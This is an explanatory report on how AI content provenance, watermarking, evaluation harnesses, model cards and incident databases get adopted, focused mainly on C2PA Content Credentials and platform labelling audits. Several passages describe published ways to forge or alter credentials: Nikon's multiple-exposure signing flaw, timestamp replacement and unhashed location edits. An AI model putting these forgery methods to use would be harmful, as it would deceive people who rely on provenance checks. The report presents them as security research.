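# How AI safety standards and tools get adopted: content provenance, watermarks, evaluation harnesses, model cards and incident databases

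## What adoption means for a safety standard or tool

AI safety standards and tools are shared specifications, programs and document formats that help people recognise AI-generated content, test how AI systems behave, and record what goes wrong. Since about 2018, non-profits, university researchers, industry coalitions and governments have built many of them. Most are free, and for most of that time no law required anyone to use them. Their benefit to the public therefore depends on adoption, which means that the companies that train AI models and the platforms that carry AI-generated content use the tools, and that someone acts on the results.

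### Five families of tools

The main open specification for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. C2PA (2021) announced in February 2021 that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic had formed the coalition. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content", which include where the content came from and how it changed. Data in the C2PA format is publicly called Content Credentials. It travels as metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound itself, such as a photo's date and camera model. The data is protected by a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if someone alters the file.

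A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, sound or word choice of the content itself, rather than in its metadata, that a machine can detect and a person normally cannot. Google DeepMind released its watermark, SynthID, as a trial product in August 2023, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Reading a watermark requires a detector, a tool that looks for one provider's signal rather than guessing from style.

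Evaluation harnesses are programs that run tests on AI models in a standard way and record the scores. The tests are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, so that people can compare results for different models. The research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute each publish an open-source harness, whose code anyone may read, use and change.

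The two main forms of model documentation are model cards and system cards. A model card is a short structured document that states a model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, trace the format from 2019 work by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose models, publish longer safety reports called system cards with major releases.

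Incident databases collect reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, as aviation authorities do for crashes and near misses. The definition of an incident varies between databases and between laws.

| Tool | Who made it | First public | Who has to act for it to work | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | C2PA | 2021 | Makers of cameras, editing software and AI generators; then platforms | People who see the media |
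| SynthID | Google DeepMind | 2023 | The company whose AI makes the content; then whoever checks it | People who see the media |
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | 2020–21 | One researcher or team | The same researcher or team |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 2024 | One researcher or team | The same researcher or team |
| Model cards | Mitchell and colleagues, at Google | 2019 | Whoever uploads a model | Developers who build on the model, and their users |
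| System cards | OpenAI, then other frontier developers | 2022 | The developer | Customers, outside researchers, regulators |
| AI Incident Database | Partnership on AI, a non-profit | 2020 | People who notice and report incidents | Designers and regulators of later systems |

### Who pays and who gains

The two evaluation harnesses are the only cases where the people who do the work also get most of the benefit. By contrast, a company that marks the images its AI generates pays engineers to build the marking, and may irritate customers who would rather not advertise that they used AI. The marking mainly benefits people who come across the images later, who may never have bought anything from the company.

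Economists would call this a public good, or something close to one. Strictly, a public good is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less of it for anyone else, and from which nobody can exclude others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. The entry's figures are for a shared radio station, but they apply equally well to the streetlight. Suppose the light is worth 100 to each neighbour and costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob is better off keeping his money, and Sally can reason the same way about him. So neither pays and they get no streetlight, although both would have preferred to share the cost.

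Safety tools fit this pattern only loosely, because some of their benefit goes to people other than the adopter. A company that marks its images may earn some trust or avoid trouble with a regulator. Those returns alone have to cover the cost of marking, since the company isn't paid for the benefit to strangers who see the images.

Another difficulty is that some tools are close to useless until many people have them. This is a network effect, and the standard example is the fax machine. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes it with a small model. Each potential user compares a cost, *c*, with a benefit, *b*, that grows as others adopt, and joins only once *b* is larger than *c*. In the simplest version, a network of *n* users is worth *n* − 1 to each of them, one unit for every other person they can reach, so the first fax machine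 is worth nothing to its owner. If nobody's benefit exceeds the cost at the start, nobody adopts, even if everyone would gain by joining together. Fax machines spread because companies bought them to connect their own offices, which made them useful from the first day.

The problem is worse for tools that prove something is authentic. Ozment and Schechter illustrate this with signed email. Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If everybody signed their mail, he could discard it as a forgery. But as long as many honest people do not sign, he can infer very little from the missing signature. He can accept all unsigned mail, which defeats the purpose of signatures, or refuse it all and cut himself off from everyone who has not adopted them.

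As long as most genuine photographs carry no Content Credentials, their absence is no reason to suspect a picture. The watermark detector on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page covers only files from Google and from partners that include OpenAI and NVIDIA, so when it finds no watermark, another company's AI may still have made the picture.

Unlike a fax machine, a kitchen scale is useful even if nobody else owns one. An evaluation harness is mostly like the scale, because it saves a researcher from writing the test code as soon as it is installed, whether or not anyone else uses it. Wider use adds a secondary benefit, since scores become comparable once others run the same tests. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) reviewed internet standards that had spread or failed to spread, and concluded that standards succeed most easily when the people who must deploy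 them are also the ones who gain most from them.

### Four levels of adoption

A standard can be called "adopted" when a company has signed a pledge to support it, or when a newsroom rejects photographs based on it. Four levels of adoption distinguish such cases.

A tool is *announced* when an organisation has publicly said that it supports the tool or will use it. It is *available* when the organisation has shipped it and users who look for it can switch it on. It is *on by default* when it works without the user doing anything. It is *relied on* when someone else uses its output to decide something, as when a picture editor rejects a photo or a regulator asks for changes before a model is released.

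An imaginary program called Saywho attaches a signed note to a voice recording, stating whether a person or an AI system produced the voice. Forty phone and software makers pledge support at a summit. Fifteen ship it within two years, but twelve of those leave it off by default, with the switch three menus deep. The other three, which sell most of the world's phones, turn it on for everybody, and soon a billion recordings a month carry the note. Saywho's makers could truthfully advertise forty partners and a billion recordings, even if the program had protected no one from a faked voice because no bank, court, newsroom or messaging app checked the notes.

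Suppose instead that there had been no summit and no default, but a single bank's fraud team used Saywho to check every recorded instruction to move money. The program would be stopping thefts even though almost nobody had heard of it. A tool can therefore reach the last level of adoption with hardly any adoption at the other levels.

The gap between available and on by default deserves particular attention, because software has often stalled there. For years every major browser and web server could encrypt the connection between a website and its visitor, but only a minority of sites did so, because each site's administrator had to decide to set it up. Thaler and Aboba distinguish nearly the same stages. They separate protocols that have no mainstream implementation, protocols that nobody has deployed (including those present in a device but switched off), and protocols that are deployed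 but that no application uses.

They also caution that an average protocol needs something like five to ten years before anyone can fairly call it a failure. By that measure, model cards, at seven years, and C2PA, at nearly six, are old enough to judge. SynthID, at three, and Inspect, at two, are too new, so a blank at the relied-on level should count against them less.

### How the counts can mislead

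The evidence in these cases comes mostly from audits with test posts, counts of documents, download and contributor figures, and lists of signatories. Signatory lists show who has announced support. Downloads show, at best, that a tool is available and that a person or program downloaded it. Reliance leaves few public traces, so evidence of it depends heavily on adopters' own statements.

An audit with test posts is the most direct way to check whether a default works. The auditor makes AI images and videos, uploads them, and counts how many the platform labels as made or edited with AI. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, did this with 516 posts on five large platforms in 2025 and found correct labels on 169, about a third. Claire Wardle of Cornell University told its reporters that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working".

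The percentage from an audit still depends on what the auditor chose to post. When Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 new files, the results depended on which tool had made each file, which device had uploaded it and which platform had received it. A different mix would have changed the overall percentage even if every platform's code had stayed the same. A missing label also doesn't show where the failure occurred, because a platform cannot read credentials that a file doesn't have. Meta, for example, did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai, although it had a seat on C2PA's steering committee.

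Document counts mislead mainly through the choice of denominator. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 44.2% of model repositories on Hugging Face had a model card in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share at 67%, and Chae and colleagues put it at 99.6% in January 2026. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chae and colleagues examined only the 500 most-downloaded models, while the 67% covers well over 1.5 million. Popular models had cards in 2022 as well: the minority of repositories with a card drew 90.5% of all downloads. The 67% and 99.6% figures are both right and should be reported together, because a developer will almost certainly find a card for a well-known model but quite often won't for one picked at random.

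An empty document also adds as much to a count as a full one. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific content for 75.2% of those 500 popular models, but they measured this by searching for safety-related keywords, which is a low bar. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 machine-readable inventories that software generated from Hugging Face repositories. The model-card fields in them were less than 20% complete on average. Some model-card text is filled in automatically. Of the 639 cards that Liang and colleagues found with a section on environmental impact, 542 had wording in that section that matched a template from an automatic model-building tool.

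Download counts are a less reliable measure of adoption than most people who quote them realise. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install shared code, does not display them. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives several reasons, including that the counts are "highly inaccurate". Copies saved on users' own machines lower the count, scripts can inflate it, and unofficial copies of the index can push it either way. *PyPI in the face*, by the developer Loïc Estève, examines scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package with around 100 million downloads a month and 1.2 million monthly visitors to its website. More than half of one day's downloads came from Amazon's version of Linux, which suggests automated jobs on rented servers rather than people installing the package by hand. Scikit-learn also had about 1.2 times as many downloads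 as joblib, even though it cannot run without joblib. Estève offers some guesses but admits to not really understanding what the numbers describe. Download counts are probably good enough to show that a harness is widely used, but they cannot show which of two harnesses with similar counts is used more.

Contributor counts, the number of people whose changes a project has accepted, at least count mostly real people. But someone who corrected a typo counts the same as someone who maintained the project for three years, and forty contributors from one employer are weaker evidence that a project has spread than ten contributors from ten different employers.

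Signatory lists need the most care, because signing is so easy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Based on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, the average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. These scores measure only visible compliance, since some companies may have done more than they published. The companies did best on the pledge about watermarks and provenance, averaging 92%, but partly because half of them made no models that produce the audio or visual content it covered, and so passed without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still good, though Apple scored zero.

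The number of signatories also doesn't show how much each signature matters. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to its code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. They include OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and a county council in Transylvania. One signature from a company whose models produce millions of images changes more of what people see than a hundred from small advertising agencies.

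A count of members can also be repeated as a count of users. The Content Authenticity Initiative is a community that Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance technology. The news-industry standards body IPTC explains that people often confuse it with C2PA, which writes the specification. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives the community "more than 6,000 members". C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials". Both numbers very probably come from the same list. If so, the 6,000 figure measures adoption only at the announced level and doesn't show how many members have shipped anything.

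## Content Credentials: signing media at its source

Content Credentials grew out of two earlier projects. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative began in 2019 to help photographers and illustrators keep their names attached to their work as it moved around the internet. The BBC and Microsoft worked on Project Origin, which aimed to let viewers check that a news clip with a broadcaster's logo really came from that broadcaster. Both projects needed a history that travels with a file and that nobody can change without detection, and in 2021 the companies behind them set up C2PA to write a single specification.

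A steering committee made up mostly of large companies runs C2PA. Sony has had a seat since March 2022 and is co-chair as of December 2026, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. OpenAI joined in May 2024, as it announced in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. Google and Meta joined the same year, and TikTok joined in July 2026. Companies that sign or carry content therefore write the rules for signing, keep the list of trusted signers and run the scheme that certifies products.

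### How a photograph gets its credentials

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. It then computes a hash of the file, which is a short string of characters. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The camera must leave the space reserved for the credentials out of the calculation, and the specification lets it leave out other parts too, such as location data.

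Next, the camera gathers the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, the signed block that C2PA attaches to a file.

A signature is little use unless you know whose key produced it. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular manufacturer's camera. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities whose certificates software should accept when it checks a signature, much as web browsers keep a list of authorities that can vouch for websites. The camera may also get a timestamp from an independent service as evidence of when it signed.

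The photographer's agency then crops and brightens the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program adds a second manifest, which lists the changes, refers to the first manifest, contains a hash of the new version and has its own signature. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone exports the finished picture, because signing takes work and a long chain of manifests is harder to check. If the agency wants to remove the photographer's name, the program deletes that assertion and records the removal in the new manifest.

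A reader can later open the picture in a checking program, or validator, which recalculates the hash, tests the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list. *Digital Provenance*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists the specification's separate grades for the result as well-formed, valid and trusted. Credentials signed with a homemade certificate can be valid if nothing has changed since signing, but they won't be trusted.

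None of these steps can establish that the flood happened in the place named in the caption. C2PA also states that it cannot prevent someone from removing the credentials completely, and platforms often remove them on upload. Some companies add a watermark so that a stripped file can be matched with its credentials again.

### Which products sign

The table shows where the main makers stood in early December 2026.

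| Maker | First signed content | What gets signed | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 2021, in a trial version of Photoshop | Edits, if the user chooses; images from its Firefly generator automatically | Available; on by default in Firefly |
| Leica | 2023, with the M11-P | Photographs | Available |
| Sony | 2023, in trials with news organisations | Photographs; video for news organisations only | Available, with a paid licence for individuals |
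| OpenAI | 2024, with DALL·E 3 | AI-generated images | On by default |
| Samsung | 2025, with the Galaxy S25 | Only pictures edited with AI | On by default for those pictures |
| Google | 2025, with the Pixel 10 | Photographs; later also images from its AI generators | On by default |
| Nikon | August 2025, with the Z6III | Photographs | Available for nine days, then withdrawn |
| Canon | May 2026 | Photographs by news organisations | Available to them |
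| Fujifilm, Panasonic | None yet | Nothing | Announced |

Much of the recent camera news in the table comes from Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, a report for the trade site RedShark News. Nearly all the dedicated cameras are at the available level, and their owners often have to get a certificate before they can sign images. Nikon owners had to apply for one and load it onto the camera, while Sony owners have to buy one.

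The Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs without the owner having to ask. The Content Authenticity Initiative credits it with bringing provenance to millions of people. It very likely produces more signed photographs than all the dedicated cameras together, though nobody seems to have published a count. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials only to pictures that the owner had altered with AI and left ordinary snapshots unsigned, so Rubinlake overstates what Samsung did when it describes the S25, like the Pixel, as a phone that signs at the moment of capture. Both phones' credentials can help someone spot an edited picture, but only Google's can also help someone show that a picture is genuine.

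C2PA launched a conformance programme in 2025 to test whether products follow the specification. Unlike the coalition's member counts, the programme's public registry, the Conformance Explorer, lists actual products that have passed. The Content Authenticity Initiative described the programme, the specification and an extension to it as the start of a shift from "supported" to "relied upon". How far anyone should rely on the credentials depends on what happens when a signer fails, as Nikon already had.

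### Nikon's nine days

Nikon was the first camera manufacturer to join C2PA, in 2021. It announced signing for its Z6III in October 2024 (Nikon, 2024) and released the feature on 27 August 2025. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. It did not describe the fault at the time, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) connected it to the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. A user could combine a signed photograph with an unsigned one, and the camera would sign the result. The photographer Adam Horshack used the flaw to put a genuine Nikon signature on an AI-generated image.

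Nikon had to do more than repair the camera, because the false pictures already in circulation would still have passed a check. Later in September it told users that it was revoking every certificate it had issued, so genuine photographs lost their proof along with the forgeries. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported Nikon's statement that nobody could use the affected credentials as proof of provenance anymore.

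Revocation works only if validators check for it, and many did not. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that a complete fix would need changes to the checking tools, which Nikon doesn't control. The German technology site heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites kept accepting the false images. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they ran Horshack's image through two validators. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

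C2PA can add a manufacturer to its trust list in an afternoon, but to revoke that trust, it has to reach every program that reads credentials. Browser makers have struggled with the same problem for decades, even though they control the browsers. Nikon's service had still not returned by December 2026.

### What the signature secures

The Nikon image was one example in a much broader critique of C2PA by Golaszewski and colleagues, mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Their full study, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, covers version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators and an early version of the conformance programme. It includes a formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and search for ways an attacker could make two parties believe different things.

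That search turned up a problem with timestamps. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Validators then display the new date without a warning, and a picture of an old flood might seem to come from this week. The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which stores location data in bytes that the hash leaves out. The validator Proofmode Verify did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

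Content Credentials can stop validating as they age. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot passed its checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, partly because of expired certificates, although nobody had changed the file. This is awkward for anyone who wants to sign election material, since US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The researchers also criticised the conformance programme for certifying products largely on the basis of manufacturers' own reports, without anyone examining the source code or testing how the products worked. The programme also set no security requirements for validators, which helps to explain how two certified validators could produce opposite results for the same picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative had presented the programme as a guarantee that products behave consistently.

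Some of these weaknesses come from deliberate choices about privacy. Leaving location out of the hash lets a photographer delete it later without breaking the signature. Checking for revoked certificates is optional because the permitted method requires the validator to query the issuer about a specific certificate, which reveals to the issuer that someone is looking at that signer's work. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that a validator could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, but the specification forbids this. Their proposal seems better, although a list of every withdrawn phone or camera key could become long.

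The study finds that C2PA meets none of five security goals, but C2PA itself claims only two of them: that validators can detect tampering with the credentials, and that they can detect changes to the parts of the file the hash covers. The researchers added the other three because they think any such system needs them. C2PA never claimed to protect location data outside the hash, so the altered Pixel photograph shows a gap in the design more than a failure to meet a stated goal. The revocation problem is more serious, because someone with a stolen key can defeat the two goals that C2PA does claim.

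Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from early 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addresses none of the remaining concerns.

The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. In January 2025, however, the US National Security Agency (NSA), with Australian and other allied agencies, had published guidance backing Content Credentials, which the NSA described as part of an effective and robust standard. One of the critique's eleven authors works at the NSA.

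Critics also object to how people promote the technology. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that advertising has blurred the difference between provenance and authenticity, meaning whether a picture truthfully represents events. Rubinlake cites a commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, for a similar warning about what these systems can deliver. C2PA claims less in its own documents than some of its advocates do. In its specification, it does not judge whether the information in a manifest is good or bad, and validation shows only that a known signer attached the information and that the protected parts have not changed.

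Even with these flaws, a signature is useful extra evidence for a picture editor who also phones the photographer. But it would be reckless to treat it as conclusive in a court case that depends on one image and involves a motivated forger.

### Credentials that identify people

A file's recorded history may also identify the person who made it. The human rights group WITNESS describes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously. Mike Masnick retold the scenario on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026 and pointed out that provenance rules meant for AI could expose someone who had not used AI.

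The core specification doesn't require a signer to give a personal name and leaves the details of identity to other specifications. C2PA acknowledges that the security of identity information depends on which of these the creator chooses. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) examine the consequences, including how outside identity systems connect to the credentials and how companies might store provenance data as a new source of information about people. They also warn that companies building C2PA into their products may override its privacy guidance.

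C2PA says it considered these risks from the start. The standard is opt-in by design, software can redact assertions, and a published harms assessment led to guidance for companies that build the standard into their products. Sam Gregory of WITNESS worked on that assessment, and WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, so the filmmaker example comes from a group that wants provenance to work. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on cryptographic methods that would reveal less about the signer.

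The opt-in defence is the weakest of these. The filmmaker had formally chosen to use the software, but she would have lost the distribution deal if she had refused. If more buyers and broadcasters ask for credentials, more people will be in her position. Clear warnings at export and defaults that leave names out would protect her better than the right to decline.

### Apple's separate scheme

Apple does not appear on the list of C2PA's adopters. In August 2026, people examining a test version of its iOS 27 software found an unreleased feature called Apple Reference Image. The news site 9to5Mac concluded that Apple appeared to be "going its own way". Cult of Mac reported that the feature was apparently not based on C2PA, because it seemed to depend on the iPhone's own hardware and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of privacy-protecting servers.

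Apple confirmed this in September, when it announced the feature for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) gave two main reasons for not using C2PA. Other systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone's software can replace the picture before signing. Signing can also tie a photograph to a public identity, either the photographer's or the device's, which is dangerous for people working under hostile governments.

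The first concern was well founded. In August, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) had shown that people can forge signed photographs from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme.

Apple moved the signature into the image sensor. When the owner chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the raw pixel values before they reach any other part of the phone. The phone also collects a timestamp from Apple before the picture and another after it. If the timestamps are 14:00 and 14:16, the photograph was taken between those times. Apple calls the resulting file a digital negative. It stays on the phone and can't be viewed as a picture until the owner chooses to develop it.

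The phone sends the negative to Apple's servers to be developed. The servers check the sensor's signature, turn the raw values into a picture and sign it with Apple's key. Every reference image gets the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. Apple can also revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor without naming the photographer.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, judged Apple's feature the most reliable approach yet to showing that a photograph depicts reality. Apple briefed him before the launch, but he has argued for something similar for more than a decade and approached Apple about it around 2016. He noted that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks catch a photograph of a screen. Developers whose reactions appear in InfoQ's *Apple Reference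 Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same objection, that a sensor will sign the light from a monitor displaying a fake. They also pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

Apple's reference image gives the viewer an untouched original to compare with the edited version, whereas C2PA records the edits made in between. News organisations need some of that record. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* observes that picture editors routinely crop, adjust exposure and add captions, and that these honest changes alter a file's fingerprint just as deceptive ones would. C2PA also works across many manufacturers and covers AI-generated images, which never pass through a camera sensor. Even so, Apple's separate scheme is a setback for C2PA. A newsroom that wants to check photographs from the public must now deal with two systems, and Apple, which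 is outside the coalition, makes what it calls the world's most popular camera.

### What the signer gets

Sony began selling signatures to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. A licence costs $24.99 a year, and the middle plan adds $7.99 a month for 30 credits, for a total of about $121 a year before tax. The customer gets a web report showing that a particular Sony camera took the picture, when, and roughly how it was edited afterwards. The report can also use depth information recorded with the picture to show that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a picture on a screen, though this check is sometimes inconclusive.

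Sony gives the report its own web address, so the photographer can send the link directly to a client or a competition judge. The report is useful even if no social network ever displays a credential and no other photographer signs anything.

This helps explain why camera makers adopted signing early. Their professional customers earn a living from pictures that people need to believe, and AI images threaten that living. Nikon presented signing as a way to protect people and businesses in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. Camera makers also risk less by marking their output than sellers of AI image generators do, because few buyers mind proof that their camera took the photograph.

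Adobe had its own reasons to support signing. Its customers include artists who want credit for their work and organisations that fear impersonation, and it could add signing to programs they already used. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (2024) gave the example of political campaigns attaching credentials to their own material before the US election. The British government has a similar motive. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial of signing some official content so the public could recognise it.

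Truepic, one of C2PA's founders, sells image verification to businesses. Ibrahim (2026), a Truepic executive, argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that AI systems that help decide matters such as car insurance claims should use authenticated pictures. Truepic would profit if they did, but the incentive he describes is real, because an insurer loses money when it pays out on a fake dent. The insurer can also require a signed photograph before it pays.

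Nikon took four years after joining C2PA to ship a signing feature, and Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard but not released any products that use it. The makers that did ship have mostly served customers who need to prove something to a known recipient, such as an editor, a client or an insurer. Someone scrolling past the photo of the flooded street on a phone has no such relationship with the photographer, and will see the credentials only if the platform keeps and displays them.

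## Platforms and publishers: whether anyone reads the credentials

When someone posts the picture of the flooded street on a social network, other users almost never receive the original file. The platform's software decodes the picture, shrinks it to a few standard sizes and recompresses each copy as a new file. Metadata survives only if the software is programmed to copy it. Even then, the recompressed picture no longer matches the camera's hash, so the platform would need to add its own signed manifest, as an editing program does.

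Platforms were removing metadata long before C2PA existed, because smaller files load faster and a photo's metadata can contain the coordinates of somebody's home. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance for developers that the working groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats encourage the practice. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* describes a campaign that IPTC launched in 2011 to get embedded data preserved. C2PA suggests that a company worried about file size could move the manifest to a server and leave a link in the file, but that doesn't help if the platform deletes the link too.

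A platform that receives a signed file can read the credential, show users a label based on it, and pass it on with the picture, but it may do only some of these. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also label a picture and then discard the credential, so anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere has no credential to check.

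Most of the platforms' effort has gone into labels for AI content, which don't help a photographer show that a flood was real. YouTube introduced a label for genuine footage, "Captured with a camera", in October 2024. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), the first video with the label came from Truepic, the label appeared in the expanded description, and creators had to follow a careful workflow to qualify.

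### Audits with test posts

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers see only if they click through.

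One clip cannot give a reliable failure rate, but all eight platforms removed the credentials, which suggests that hardly any platform was passing them on. The missing labels are harder to judge because TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images.

Indicator's two audits used far more files. In the October 2025 audit, platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

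For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then used the results to work out which signals each platform was reading.

| Platform | AI items labelled | OpenAI's credentials | Google's credentials | Meta's IPTC field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
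| LinkedIn | 67% | Read | Read | Not read |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read | Not read | Read |
| YouTube | About half | Read | Unclear | Not read |
| TikTok | About a third | Unclear | Unclear | Not read |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Not read | Not read | Read in some images |

Although images from meta.ai lacked Content Credentials, Meta marked them using an older IPTC photo metadata field that records how a picture was made. The field is unsigned, so anyone can change it, but it is good enough for labelling a file that nobody has tampered with. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube ignored the field.

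Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a C2PA manifest but used different versions of the specification. Pinterest's software could read OpenAI's simpler manifest but not Google's more complex one. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both the manifest and the older field.

LinkedIn and Pinterest both reached 67%, but LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed Google's. If the three companies' tools supplied roughly equal numbers of test files, each platform would score about two-thirds, and a program with both platforms' abilities would have labelled nearly all the files.

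Some files lose their metadata before any platform receives them. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services look for. Cropping had the same effect.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies sign 80% of the files their tools make, that 70% of those files still have their credentials when a platform checks them, and that the platform labels 60% of the files that do. About 34% of all the files would then get a label (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), although each stage works more often than not.

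If the AI companies signed every file, the share of files labelled would rise only to 42%. If instead the platform labelled every file whose data survived, the share would reach 56%. For 90% of all files to be labelled, three equally reliable stages would each have to succeed nearly 97% of the time.

At a labelling rate of 34%, about two-thirds of AI pictures appear without a label, alongside genuine photographs that also have none. Viewers used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is real. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned Indicator that inconsistent and incomplete labelling could affect online trust in unexpected ways.

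### Two members of the steering committee

Meta had the most difficulty with video. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, ruled on one such case in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). During the war of June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it. Nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case.

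Meta's software could automatically add its standard AI label only to still images, using their metadata. For video and sound, Meta relied mainly on uploaders to disclose that they had used AI, and a fake news page would not do that. The Haifa video had apparently started on TikTok, and similar posts appeared on Instagram and X. Even if its maker had signed it, the other platforms could have used the credentials only if the first platform had preserved them.

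In March 2026 the Board told Meta to attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, and to show users any existing credentials. Meta answered in May. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the company declined to create separate rules for AI content and described three other recommendations as partially implemented. He thought partial implementation was not good enough.

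TikTok started earlier, and in May 2024 became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials (Fortune, 2024). Two years later it announced a seat on C2PA's steering committee and an in-app guide to recognising AI content, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The coalition's chair praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation", and C2PA (2026) said TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated.

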